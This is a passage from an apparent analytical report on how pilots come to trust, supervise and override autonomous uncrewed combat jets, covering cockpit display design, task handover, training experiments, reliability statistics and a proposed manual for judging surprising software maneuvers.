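The phone comparison suits functions like terrain avoidance, which work in the background and have one obvious purpose, but it suits target proposals less well. A caller who reaches a wrong number notices at once and hangs up. A display that labelled a doubtful target only as "launcher" would make the decision feel easy by hiding the reason it was hard. Designers can simplify the decision by leaving out irrelevant information, as long as the display still shows that the identification is doubtful.

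The table applies this to the pilot directing an uncrewed jet over the valley. The choices follow from the evidence above, but nobody has tested this arrangement in a cockpit.

| When to show it | What to show | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Always, in a fixed place | Who is doing each task, whether attacks need approval or go ahead unless vetoed, the age of the last message from the jet, and how to stop it | The pilot can't safely guess these, and a glance is enough to read them |
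| With every target proposal, without asking | The chance that it is right in these conditions, the strongest evidence for and against it, and any commander's limit that applies | Pilots may not ask, least of all when a proposal looks easy |
| On request | Why the jet chose its route, the full scoring of other vehicles, and detailed fuel calculations | These rarely change what the pilot does in the next few seconds |
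| Only by exception | A mode change the pilot didn't order, a sensor failure that affects the search, or a departure from the ordered route | The pilot needs to know at once, but would waste attention checking for it |

With display by exception, a quiet screen could mean that all is well or that the link has failed, so the display always shows how old the jet's last message is. Cues also have to be rare enough that pilots don't learn to ignore them.

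Voluntary handover should be the default for most tasks, given how it improved the Army pilots' understanding. But in the three experiments reported in *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences* (Rowan, 2023), with 120 people in total, workload stayed higher for a time after a task passed between manual and automatic control. Software that reacts to workload could therefore make the pilot busier with one handover and so trigger another. Designers can reduce this risk by leaving a wide gap between the thresholds for taking a task and giving it back, and by setting a minimum time between changes.

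A forced handover is justified when the action would come too late if it waited for the pilot, and the right action doesn't depend on the commander's intent. Avoiding the ground and moving an uncrewed jet out of the way of the pilot's own aircraft meet both conditions. Attacking a vehicle doesn't meet the second, however little time is left, because the commander may want it left alone.

When a forced handover is justified, the system should warn the pilot if there is time, explain afterward why it took over, and let the pilot take control back quickly. Vogl and colleagues also recommend a clear justification and a quick way to regain control. The system should act only on the task in danger. For example, if it swerves the jet to avoid a collision, it should not also change the jet's search area.

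Handing a task back to the pilot needs just as much care. If the software's confidence drops in the middle of a search, it might return the job to a pilot who is already in a fight and who would have to work out what the jet had covered before continuing. The jet should instead default to a safe action, such as circling out of range of known missile sites with its weapons held, until the pilot accepts the task.

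## Training crews through repeated practice

Pilots interpret displays based on how they expect the aircraft to behave, and they form most of that expectation in training. Practice changes a crew in two ways that are easy to confuse. Its members learn to give clearer orders, read the screen faster and judge proposals more accurately. They can also learn how reliable the aircraft is. A pilot could fly fifty practice searches and become very quick at answering prompts, yet have no idea how often the jet mistakes a fuel truck for a launcher, because nobody checked whether it had identified the objects correctly.

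### From the classroom to the debrief

Military aviators learn to fly a crewed aircraft through classroom instruction, drills on single tasks, full missions in a simulator and live flight, with a debrief after each mission. A U.S. Naval Institute article argues that the Navy should build trust in autonomous wingmen in much the same way, because aviators already learn to trust their aircraft and each other through this process. Each stage can teach aviators something about an uncrewed jet that the others can't.

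A classroom instructor can describe failures that the crew will probably never meet during practice. For example, a camouflage net may defeat software that recognizes launchers mainly by outline, but a pilot who trains on a range without nets would not find out. In *Considerations for Adapting Training Technologies for Manned-Unmanned Teaming Operations*, Navy training researchers Anania, Atkinson and colleagues (2020) recommend lessons and refreshers on a system's reliability and limits. They also note that pilots have trouble applying in the aircraft what they learned about its automation on the ground, a well-documented weakness of classroom teaching.

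In a part-task drill, a pilot repeats one small piece of the job and sees the right answer after every attempt. A pilot might see 25 proposals in a whole mission but could judge that many in about seven minutes of drilling. But the drill leaves out the pilot's other tasks, so it can't show whether the pilot will still look at the evidence while flying and listening to the radio.

A full-mission simulator restores that competition for attention. Instructors can also stage events that would be too dangerous on a training range, such as enemy return fire. They know what every simulated vehicle is, so they can score each of the software's proposals. However, the simulated camera produces only the kinds of poor image that its builders thought to include.

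Live flight exposes the software to real haze and radio interference, and to sensor faults that nobody modeled. It also puts the pilot at risk, for instance when an uncrewed jet is flying in formation a few hundred feet away.

In the debrief, the crew can learn about mistakes it missed in the air. If the jet finished a search without any alarms, the pilot watching would count it as a success until someone compared the jet's track with the range's list of targets and found that the jet had skipped a side road with a launcher on it.

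### What 45 minutes of drill changed

*Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters* (Hurault, Jarry and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a part-task drill by researchers at the French air force academy. Forty military aircrew wearing virtual reality headsets flew a simulated fighter at low altitude for 15 minutes. Ten times in each flight, a cockpit display showed a sensor image containing a target and a reference object, with a sentence, presented as coming from a drone, describing where the target was relative to the reference. Participants had ten seconds to judge whether the sentence was correct.

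After the first flight, 18 of the participants spent 45 minutes at an ordinary computer judging 160 more of these sentences. After each one, the screen showed for five seconds whether they were right, along with a compass aligned with the image to help them see why. The other 22 were free to leave. Everyone flew the simulator again 24 hours later, without feedback.

| Group | Errors, first flight | Errors, a day later | Response time, first flight | Response time, a day later |
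|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained (18) | 48% | 25% | 7.5 s | 6.0 s |
| Untrained (22) | 51% | 43% | 7.9 s | 7.1 s |

The trained group improved significantly more than the untrained group in both accuracy (*p* = .009) and speed (*p* = .002). Their desk training carried over to a cockpit in which they also had to fly, and a part-task drill is of little use without that transfer.

Half of the sentences were true, so guessing would have been wrong 50 percent of the time, and both groups started at about that level. Improving to three right answers in four is a real gain for 45 minutes of work, but it may partly reflect people coming to understand an unfamiliar task. Participants were about 24 years old on average, so most were probably early in their careers, and experienced crews might start higher and gain less. The untrained group did nothing in between, so the experiment can't separate the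 effect of the feedback from the effect of seeing 160 more examples.

Hurault and colleagues did not measure trust. Their drill was also a poor way to learn how reliable a drone is, because they made the sentences correct exactly half the time. A participant who expected the same accuracy from a real CCA would be relying on a rate chosen to suit the experiment.

Skill at checking still matters to trust, because a pilot who can tell good proposals from bad ones can see how often the software is wrong. It also affects which proposals the pilot approves. Suppose, as an illustration, that pilots judged the 25 proposals over the valley with the error rates from the second flight, and were equally likely to misjudge a launcher and a harmless vehicle. At the untrained group's error rate of 43 percent, a pilot would approve about 11 vehicles, of which about three would be launchers. At the trained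 group's 25 percent, the pilot would approve about nine, of which about four would be launchers. Training would raise the share of approvals that were correct from 25 to 43 percent, a large improvement but still far below the 90 percent that a pilot might need before firing.

### What a clean record rules out

It takes many sorties to learn how reliable a system is. If the software has a probability *p* of failing on each sortie, independently of the others, the chance that *n* sorties in a row go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A clean record rules out a failure rate with 95 percent confidence if a system with that rate would produce such a record less than one time in 20. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the highest failure rate that the record can't rule out is about 3/*n*.

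The shortcut is poor for very short records, so the table uses the exact formula.

| Sorties flown | Highest failure rate not ruled out, if none failed | The same, if one failed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 86% |
| 30 | 10% | 15% |
| 100 | 3% | 5% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |

Thirty sorties without a failure rule out only failure rates above roughly 10 percent, though they probably feel like strong evidence to the pilot who flew them. Ruling out rates above 1 percent takes 300 such sorties, or almost three years for a pilot who flies with an uncrewed jet twice a week. Similarly, a pilot who must be 90 percent sure before approving a strike would need to see about 30 correct target proposals in a row, in similar conditions, to establish that the software is that good.

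A squadron can gather evidence of a system's reliability faster than a single pilot can. If 20 pilots each flew 30 sorties without a failure and pooled their records, the 600 sorties would rule out failure rates above half a percent. This builds trust only if pilots give weight to sorties they didn't fly. The experience of F-16 pilots suggests that many will, since most of those who came to trust Auto GCAS had never been saved by it.

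A clean record is a guide to the next sortie only if that sortie resembles the ones counted. Suppose a function has worked without failure on 300 sorties, 270 in clear air and 30 through smoke. The record rules out failure rates above about 1 percent in clear air, but only those above about 10 percent in smoke. A squadron has only 30 relevant sorties if it must fight through smoke, and none if the enemy uses a new kind of decoy.

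The limit also assumes that someone notices every failure. If the debrief catches only half of them, the limit roughly doubles to 6/*n*, so 30 apparently clean sorties can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 20 percent.

### Software that changes overnight

A long record also loses much of its value when the software changes. In a panel discussion transcribed in the Air & Space Forces Association's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026), Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen, commander of the US Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit, which was set up in 2024 to work out how to use CCAs, described an ambition to fly, debrief, send the supplier a complaint and have a corrected version ready the next morning, though it might be "a little ways off." The day before the panel, an uncrewed jet switched from one company's mission software to another's mid-flight.

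Fast corrections should make the aircraft better, but they make it harder for a pilot to know how good it is. Strictly, the pilot has to start counting clean sorties again with each new version. A pilot who flew three clean sorties on each version could never rule out a failure rate of 60 percent from flying alone. In practice, earlier sorties are still useful evidence because a small correction probably leaves most of the aircraft's behavior unchanged, but the pilot can't tell from the cockpit which parts are unchanged.

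Suppliers could rebuild some of the track record by rerunning old missions on the new software version in simulation. The computing power seems to exist. Frank Kendall, Air Force secretary under President Biden, once flew in an F-16 modified to use AI. He told a roundtable that its testers would run a million simulations overnight to adjust the software before the next day's flight, Military Times reported. Pilots would still need someone to tell them what had changed.

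The U.S. Naval Institute article proposes certifying software, aircraft and mission together, because a pilot qualified to fly the F/A-18 isn't automatically qualified to fly the P-8. Applying this approach to software updates would mean telling crews which functions a new version affects and having them practice those functions before using them in operations. The Air Force has not settled on a method. When the panel's moderator asked how crews would adapt as the software changed, Brig. Gen. David Epperson, who commands the Air Force Warfare Center, replied, "We're not there yet."

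### Does training make trust more accurate?

Few controlled studies have tested whether training brings people's trust in a system closer to the level the system warrants. In *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) recruited 60 people from around Arizona State University and paired them as the navigator and photographer of a simulated drone. They told the pairs that the drone's pilot was a computer program, but it was a person in another room following a script.

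Each team flew five 40-minute missions, photographing 11 to 13 targets in each. The first mission had no failures, and each of the others had two. Some were equipment failures, such as the photographer's flight data disappearing. Others were failures of the pretend software, which once flew toward an enemy waypoint while reporting that it was on course.

Before the missions, the researchers gave ten teams standard training and varied it for the other 20:

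- Calibration training aimed to lower expectations. Slides warned that the software was still in development and prone to mistakes, and that users would need to persist with it. In the practice mission the pilot was slow to reply, and a researcher prompted the team to send its message again.
- Coordination training aimed to improve how the team shared information. In the practice mission, the pilot set an example by passing on and asking for information after 20 seconds, where the standard script waited 60.

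After the final mission, teams with calibration training agreed more strongly with the statement "I trusted the pilot" than teams with standard training (*p* = .002) or coordination training (*p* = .049). The calibration-trained teams' answers were about the same as after the trouble-free first mission. The groups did not differ significantly on a longer questionnaire about the pilot's ability, integrity and goodwill. Coordination training, unlike calibration training, helped teams overcome the software's failures, even though those teams ended up trusting the pilot less.

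Johnson and colleagues conclude that the warnings prepared people for failures, and that the failures therefore damaged trust less. They may be right, but the pilot performed worse in the later missions, so the steady trust could just as well have been overtrust. The researchers had no measure of how much trust the pilot deserved, and could not show that the steady trust was accurate.

Such training may also help more in a cockpit. Only the pretend software could steer the drone, so a team with doubts about it had no alternative except to give up on the target. A fighter pilot who doubts a target proposal can refuse it or order a closer look, so more accurate trust could lead to a better decision.

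Experience alone can move trust in the wrong direction. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*, a review of research in the field, describes experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people tended to assume a decision aid was trustworthy before they had used it. After working with it, they tended to neglect it, even when it performed better than they did, perhaps because they noticed its mistakes more readily than their own. The neglect disappeared when the researchers gave people continuous feedback comparing the aid's performance with theirs.

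A squadron could easily do the same by reporting after each exercise how often the software and the pilot were each right about the same vehicles. The feedback in those experiments corrected people who relied too little on a good aid. This doesn't establish whether a running score would also restrain people who rely too much on a bad aid, which is the more urgent question for weapons.

### Simulators and live flight

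Senior officers and officials mostly agree that repetition builds trust, but they disagree about the relative importance of simulators and real aircraft. Their statements are mainly opinions based on experience with other aircraft.

Kendall favors simulators with crews in the cockpits because crews can complete more trials that way. At ten simulated missions a day, a pilot would reach 300 in 30 days. Kendall also said that in simulated battles the side with CCAs was soundly beating the side without them and losing no crewed fighters. Such results would naturally raise pilots' trust, but Kendall did not say how many simulations were run, and a side can win a battle even when many of its target proposals are wrong.

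Kendall also worries that the Air Force will use early setbacks as an excuse to retreat. This is sensible, because even good software can fail early. A system that fails on 1 percent of sorties has about a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in its first 30.

Col. Timothy Helfrich, who runs the CCA program, told the panel that pilots trying out the controls at first wanted to see every piece of information and direct every small action. After watching the software perform hundreds of times in a virtual environment, they asked to see less and gave it broader orders, like plays in football. Helfrich takes this as trust, which may be well founded, but complacency would look the same from outside. He did not say how often the software had been wrong in those runs. Anania and colleagues suggest adjusting how much a system explains to suit the trainee's skill, which would let instructors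 decide when a pilot is ready to see less.

In TWZ's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen*, Lt. Cmdr. Mark Jbeily, who teaches fighter tactics for the Navy, accepts that much of the training must be simulated, because a CCA may operate dozens or hundreds of miles from the pilot who directs it. But he insists on some live flights with CCAs, and compares them to the Navy's practice of having aviators fire real missiles at target drones so that they are comfortable doing it in combat. He says the right mix of simulated and live training is still to be determined.

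Simulators can supply a long record of how an autonomous function performs, and live flights can test whether that record is accurate. If simulated runs suggest a failure rate of 1 percent but the real rate is 20 percent, 14 live sorties would have about a 96 percent chance of producing at least one failure. If the real rate is 3 percent, the same 14 sorties would produce no failures about two times in three. A few weeks of flying can therefore expose a large error in the simulator, but a small error could go unnoticed for years.

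Helfrich told the panel that software from both competing companies has so far behaved in flight as it did in the virtual environment, although the teams are still learning how to account for winds. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program also used both simulation and flight. According to DARPA (2023), Air Force test pilots took part in a simulator event on trust in January 2023, with follow-on flights to calibrate their trust. They had also flown in two-seat L-29 training jets, where cockpit sensors recorded their bodily responses for clues to whether they trusted the AI.

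### What operators did with the jets in 2026

In April, the Experimental Operations Unit flew Anduril's YFQ-44A from Edwards Air Force Base in California. The U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* quotes Jensen as saying that a warfighter, not an engineer or test pilot, controlled the prototype on every sortie. The operators used a rugged laptop to load mission plans, start the taxi and takeoff, and send it new orders in flight. They also loaded and unloaded weapons. A handful of maintainers with a few days of training kept the aircraft operating, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force’s Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA*.

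In July, the unit moved to Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where its CCAs flew with crewed aircraft. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft at Creech*, the flights were meant to develop basic tactics and procedures for using the CCAs, and members of the service's independent test center watched. In early December, two jets of each design flew roughly 1,785 miles from Creech to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first large-force exercise. *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) quotes the unit's director of operations, Lt. Col. Lyndon Bartlett, who expects "intangibles like trust in the CCA" to come from small building blocks like this one.

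These exercises let the people who will use the aircraft work with it years before CCAs are due in service in large numbers. This is much earlier than usual, and the operators' complaints can still change the design. The official accounts of April and July, though, contain very little evidence about trust. They describe sorties flown and procedures refined, but include no measure of how far operators trusted the jets or how often the jets did something wrong. Asking each operator before a sortie how likely the jet was to complete its tasks, and recording whether it did, would have taken almost no effort. The operators at Edwards also sent their orders from a laptop, whereas a fighter pilot would have to send them while flying an aircraft.

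When someone asked the unit whether it needed a guidebook and syllabus for the control tablet, Jensen answered that nobody needs a manual for a smartphone. Being that easy to use is a good standard for the controls, but pilots won't learn from easily ordering a search that the software can't recognize a launcher under a net.

### Debriefing an aircraft with no pilot

After a crewed mission, a flight lead can ask a wingman why they turned at a particular moment, and keep asking until it is clear whether the wingman misread the situation, decided badly or flew badly. Jbeily and Jensen want to do the same with uncrewed jets. In the unit's first attempts, software engineers looked through code and results while the pilots waited, and Jensen quickly concluded that this would not work in a pilot debrief.

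The unit is now working with MIT Lincoln Laboratory and others on a better method. Jensen would like to ask a large language model what the autonomy did at a given time and place, and why. Helfrich's office is finding out which commands and logic it can extract from the mission software to support this. Extracting that information matters more than being able to converse with the model, because a language model can produce a fluent reason even without the right data. The pilot therefore needs to see the recorded sensor images and the software's scores beside the explanation.

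Instructors need that access as much as pilots do. Anania and colleagues point out that instructors who do not understand what the autonomous system did cannot give the diagnostic feedback that trainees learn from. The U.S. Naval Institute article proposes specialists, called "AI explainers", who would work out why the software made its decisions and interpret them for others.

Pilots learn much more from a failure when it is correctly explained. Suppose the jet misidentifies a vehicle on one of 30 sorties. Without an explanation, the pilot can rule out only failure rates above about 15 percent, and must apply that doubt to every future sortie. If the debrief shows that the software fails when engines are cold, the pilot can distrust it at dawn and rely on it as before in the afternoon. If that explanation is wrong, the pilot will distrust the software at dawn for no reason and be unprepared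 when it fails in the afternoon.

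## Preparing crews for failures and unexpected behavior

Most practice sorties with a reliable system won't include a failure, so crews get few chances to learn from one. A pilot whose uncrewed jet has found every launcher on thirty training searches has little reason to keep checking the ground it covered, and may be slow to notice when it misses one, possibly in combat. Instructors can stage failures to prevent this. Software trained on examples creates a newer and harder problem because, unlike an autopilot following fixed rules, it sometimes does things that look like failures but are not.

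### How a good record dulls checking

People get no reward for checking a system that never fails. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe the result as a loop in which correct advice raises trust, people then put less effort into checking, and if nothing bad follows, they check even less.

*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reports that people can't monitor efficiently for hours, and that those who work with systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) adds that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, as they normally do in a fighter cockpit. Complacency affects both experts and novices, and simple practice does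 not overcome it.

*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes research in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people doing the task by hand.

Slides posted by the US National Academies use "black swan" for a failure so rare, at 0.1 percent, that the typical user never sees it. If a jet's software failed on one sortie in 1,000, a squadron of 20 pilots flying 100 sorties each per year would see about two failures a year. Each pilot would have only about a 10 percent chance of seeing one that year, and the rest would learn about the failures from others, if at all.

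Some reduction in checking is sensible. In the first of the two experiments by Manzey and colleagues, people gradually stopped looking at readings that were useful but not essential, while still opening more than 90 percent of the essential ones. A pilot who learns to look only at the engine's heat and the vehicle's outline may be saving attention rather than neglecting the job.

### Experiments with staged failures

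The most direct evidence comes from the Berlin Institute of Technology, where researchers used a simulated spacecraft life-support system. Participants monitored oxygen, pressure and temperature while an automated aid warned them of faults, identified the cause and recommended a repair. They could check the aid by opening individual readings, but also had two small side tasks.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 engineering students to use a diagnostic aid and warned all of them that it could fail. The aid worked perfectly throughout training for half of the students. It missed two of the ten training faults for the other half, and an experimenter told those students afterward which faults they had caught. Everyone then worked for 100 minutes through 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth,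 and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

| Measure | Warned only | Warned, and practiced with missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |

The warning alone helped little at the first failure. The two groups did about equally well at the next one, so the warned-only group had learned almost as much from that first failure as the other group had learned in training. The main benefit of failure training is that crews experience their first failure where it does no harm.

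The benefit did not carry over to a different kind of mistake. When the aid gave the wrong diagnosis, 74 percent of participants carried out the wrong repair, and the two groups did about equally badly. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, false diagnoses in training made people check later diagnoses more carefully, but did not make them more watchful when the aid gave no alert.

The software on an uncrewed jet can miss a launcher or label a fuel truck as one. Practice at rejecting wrong labels probably won't prompt a pilot to ask about a side road where the software marked nothing. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training cover each automated function and the ways it can fail. For the jet, that would mean simulating flights in which it skips ground it should search, mislabels objects, breaks its altitude limits or stops updating its status display, at times the crew can't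 predict.

In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues tested how 88 engineering students responded to wrong diagnoses from a diagnostic aid. Half of the students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. All of them then received either five or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a final wrong one. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail earlier followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had (*p* < .03).

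A longer run of good advice did not make people significantly more likely to follow the bad advice. Among those who had seen no failure, six of 22 followed the bad advice after five correct diagnoses, and three of 22 did so after 20. These groups are small, but the result counts against the idea that people grow steadily more careless with each correct diagnosis.

Stated trust and behavior also diverged. One early wrong diagnosis lowered students' trust ratings sharply, and it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up the loss. But students who had seen the early failure still checked more, opening 97 percent of the essential readings, compared with 92 percent for the others. A squadron that only asked pilots how much they trusted the jet could wrongly conclude that the lesson had worn off.

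Students who looked at the evidence did not always use it. Of the 11 who followed the final bad advice, five had opened every reading that contradicted it, and four of those five could not correctly report what they had seen. A rule that pilots must open the camera image before approving a target would not catch this lapse. An instructor could check for it by freezing the simulator just after an approval and asking whether the vehicle's engine was warm.

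None of these failure-training experiments used pilots, and they compressed into a few hours what takes months or years in a squadron. It is unclear how long the extra checking would last. Pilots do follow bad advice from automation, though. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots flew through simulated icing with automated aids. Accurate aids helped, but pilots with inaccurate aids did worse than those with no aid, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the advice. Inaccurate aids did more harm when they recommended an action than when they only identified the type of icing.

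Staged failures could also make crews trust the automation too little. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people who expect flawless automation may react too strongly to its errors. In the Berlin training, the aid missed one fault in five. If a jet's real failure rate is one in 100, a pilot who took such a training rate literally would expect 20 times as many failures as actually occur. Instructors can still stage failures often if they also tell crews the best estimate of the real rate.

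### Trust over 200 hours of Canadian flight tests

Flight tests expose crews to physical risks that laboratory studies of automated aids don't. The Toronto company Ribbit tested its autonomous flight software on a two-seat Challenger 2 light airplane that was optionally piloted, meaning it could fly with or without a person aboard. Between 2021 and 2023, the airplane collected about 200 hours of data while taxiing, taking off, cruising and landing. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) later analyzed those data in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* to see how the crews' trust had changed.

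One model separates a person's trust from the level of trust they need before leaving the software in control. The person intervenes when their trust is below that threshold, either because trust has dropped or because a more dangerous task has raised the threshold.

| Phase | Threshold | What moved trust | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | Very low | Trust held steady, but gentle acceleration and braking made the pilot impatient | The pilot sometimes took over to go faster |
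| Takeoff | Rising with speed, vibration and wind | A sudden nose-down movement just after liftoff lowered trust, even when it was safe | The pilot's hand hovered over the disengage switch |
| Cruise | Lower, then steady | Smoother and more precise flying than the test pilot's raised trust slowly | The pilot's hand moved away from the switch |
| Landing | The highest of the flight | Aircraft motion, difficulty and risk raised the demands on the software | The pilot's hand returned to the switch |

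Pilots may take over from software even when they trust it. In the taxi case, the software was doing what its engineers intended, but it drove too slowly for a pilot who had other things to test.

The exception in cruise was the deliberate oscillations needed to measure the airplane's stability. Test pilots accepted larger and faster oscillations when they were flying than when the software was, although they knew the software had finer control. Wang and colleagues suggest that feeling in control mattered, as did the physical stress of the roller-coaster-like ride.

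The study has serious limits. It covers two test pilots and three engineers, who reconstructed their trust afterward by reviewing videos, displays and graphs. They relied partly on the pilot's body language and on when the pilot disengaged the software. Because the participants used takeovers to draw the trust curves, the curves can't independently show that falling trust causes takeovers. Most of the researchers also worked for Ribbit. The behavioral observations are more convincing than the trust scores, and they suggest that instructors should watch where pilots put their hands.

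The analysis covers only normal operations, so it can't show how trust responds to a serious failure. It also doesn't establish whether the slow growth of trust during cruise was fully justified. Smooth, accurate flying is good evidence of how well the software keeps to its route, but little evidence of how it handles a faulty sensor.

### One faulty jet among four

A pilot may direct several uncrewed jets at once, so a failure in one raises the question of what to think of the others. Psychologists call it the pull-down effect when one unreliable machine lowers trust in the reliable ones beside it. Joseph Lyons, who reported the F-16 field study, tested this with colleagues in *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?*

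*Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) summarizes the experiment, in which 13 experienced fighter pilots, some retired, flew six scenarios in a realistic cockpit simulator. In each scenario, they watched four collaborative combat aircraft for errors, reported odd behavior and chose one aircraft to strike a ground target. Four of the scenarios included one unreliable aircraft, so each pilot saw four faulty aircraft and 20 sound ones.

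The faulty aircraft did not significantly reduce pilots' trust in the reliable ones. The researchers also gave the aircraft different names and suggested capabilities to help pilots tell them apart, but this made no clear difference. Workload was significantly higher with the unreliable aircraft than with the reliable ones. A pilot may therefore judge three reliable aircraft fairly but have less attention for them because the fourth needs watching.

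Thirteen pilots are too few to rule out that distrust of a faulty jet spreads to sound ones. If the average drop in trust toward the sound jets were half the standard deviation of that drop across pilots, usually considered a medium effect, a simple comparison of each pilot's ratings with and without a faulty jet present would miss it about six times in ten. Lyons told Dolan that the sample was "pretty small" and that other researchers need to replicate the findings. The pilots also knew they were supposed to look for errors, which may have made them more discriminating than they would be on a long patrol.

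Earlier laboratory studies differ on whether distrust spreads from a failed function to others. Bahner and colleagues found that it stayed with the function that had failed, and they contrast this with a 1996 study by Muir and Moray in which it spread between functions.

Even solid evidence that distrust of one jet doesn't spread to the others would not show that pilots had calibrated trust, because sometimes it should spread. A cracked camera lens on one jet in a group of four gives the pilot no reason to doubt the other three. But if that jet mistakes a fuel truck for a launcher because the software all four share handles cold engines badly, the others have the same weakness. A status display could help by showing whether a fault comes from one aircraft or from shared software.

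### When a surprise is correct

In the Canadian tests, a safe but unexpected movement of the nose lowered trust. Maj. Greg Search, the first US Air Force pilot to operate a CCA, thinks such moments will become routine. In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, published on the national security site War on the Rocks, Search (2026) argues that crews now have to deal with machine behavior that is both correct and unexpected.

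Search was the pilot ready to take over when the Air Force's shared autonomy software first flew on one of these aircraft. The software had to hold an altitude and an airspeed inside an area marked on a map, and work out which way to turn to stay inside. A turn the wrong way would be a fault in an autopilot, which follows a fixed rule, but trained software chooses among many possible turns, and either direction might keep the jet inside the area.

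The jet made what Search calls an inappropriate turn, and it was then put on a preplanned heading to reduce the chance of another unexpected turn and a collision. Search does not say whether the turn would have kept the jet inside the area. On a test flight with an expert on call, overriding the turn was plainly right because doing so had almost no downside.

Misjudging unexpected behavior might do more harm in combat. Search gives the example of a patrol area that loses one corner during a mission. A human pilot would probably fly along the new boundary, but the software might cut across to cover more ground. Pilots who treat every surprise as a malfunction would cancel the better route, and the Air Force would be flying the flexible aircraft it paid for as a remote-controlled one. Accepting every surprise would also be dangerous, because pilots would not stop a turn that leads to a midair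 collision.

### A manual that rates tasks for the software

Search proposes an "agent manual" for supervising autonomous aircraft. It would apply to any airframe using the same software, similar to the manuals the Air Force already publishes for missions such as flight testing. Air Combat Command has drafted three volumes of CCA flying manuals. Search has reviewed them and says crews still have no guidance on how to tell whether an agent that surprises them is "smart or broken."

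The manual would rate tasks by how hard they are for the software. People find it hard to switch from close air support to stealth bombing, but that change might be easier for the software than switching from a rectangular area to an irregular one on the same mission. Simulations would show how reliably the software does each task in each set of conditions. Crews would then compare the day's conditions with those the software was trained on.

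The rating would also depend on how much attention the pilot can spare. A pilot intercepting an enemy fighter might have time to give an uncrewed jet only one order every five minutes. At 450 knots, the jet covers about 37 nautical miles in that time, so the same patrol is riskier than it would be under an operator who can respond at once.

Such ratings would help because the same surprise means different things on easy and hard tasks. The numbers in the table are invented. Each row covers 1,000 maneuvers and assumes that 2 percent of sound maneuvers and 80 percent of faulty ones surprise the pilot.

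| Task for the software | Sound maneuvers that surprise | Faulty maneuvers that surprise | Chance that a surprise is a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (99% sound) | 20 of 990 | 8 of 10 | 29% |
| Hard (80% sound) | 16 of 800 | 160 of 200 | 91% |

A pilot who cancelled every surprising maneuver would usually be cancelling a sound one on the easy task, but nearly always a faulty one on the hard task. The odds also change with experience. If a pilot knew the software so well that only five sound maneuvers in the easy row were surprising, the chance that a surprise was a fault would rise to about 62 percent. A manual therefore cannot prescribe one correct response to surprise for every pilot.

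### The case against the manual

The ratings would be only as accurate as the simulations behind them. Search concedes that an error in the latest software update could negate any amount of training data, that sensors may supply worse data in combat than in training, and that it will be hard to reduce these risks to a probability. The Air Force also hopes to update the software very often, and each update would make some ratings outdated.

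An enemy would try to make the manual's ratings of task difficulty wrong. Browne, Harp and colleagues argue in *Ready, Fire, Aim*, an Air Force journal article, that problems of perception, data and vulnerability to adversaries undermine the whole idea of autonomous combat aircraft. If they are even partly right, an opponent with good decoys could make an easy task hard while the manual still rated it easy. The pilot would then tolerate unexpected behavior when most of it was caused by faults.

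The proposal also conflicts with how aviators learn to trust. The U.S. Naval Institute article cited earlier describes trust among aircrew, and between aircrew and aircraft, as resting on constant signs that the other will perform predictably and consistently. Flight leads do accept unexpected moves from a good wingman, which could be used to defend Search, but both pilots know the limits of the wingman's freedom, so the lead can predict what the wingman won't do.

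Finally, judging whether unexpected behavior is correct takes attention. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, up to half of the participants using the aid followed its first wrong diagnosis, and most of those who followed it had opened all the readings that contradicted it. A busy pilot who has learned to expect surprises might accept them without question. The manual doesn't exist yet, so nobody can test whether it would help.

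Rating tasks by how difficult they are for the software still seems worthwhile, because otherwise each pilot has to guess. The case for teaching crews to welcome surprises is much weaker. Crews need a quick way to sort surprises, starting with limits that apply to every maneuver, however clever.

### Judging a surprising maneuver

A pilot could ask three questions, in this order:

1. Is the maneuver inside the limits? These include the assigned area, the altitude band and the minimum distance from other aircraft. If the jet has broken a limit or is about to, the pilot overrides it with a safe order planned before the flight.
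2. Is there time to ask? The pilot estimates how long the jet can continue before an override would come too late. If that leaves enough time, the pilot opens the logic display and reads the reason.
3. What is lost by overriding? If there is no time, or the reason doesn't settle the matter, the pilot compares the cost of cancelling a sound maneuver with the harm of allowing a faulty one.

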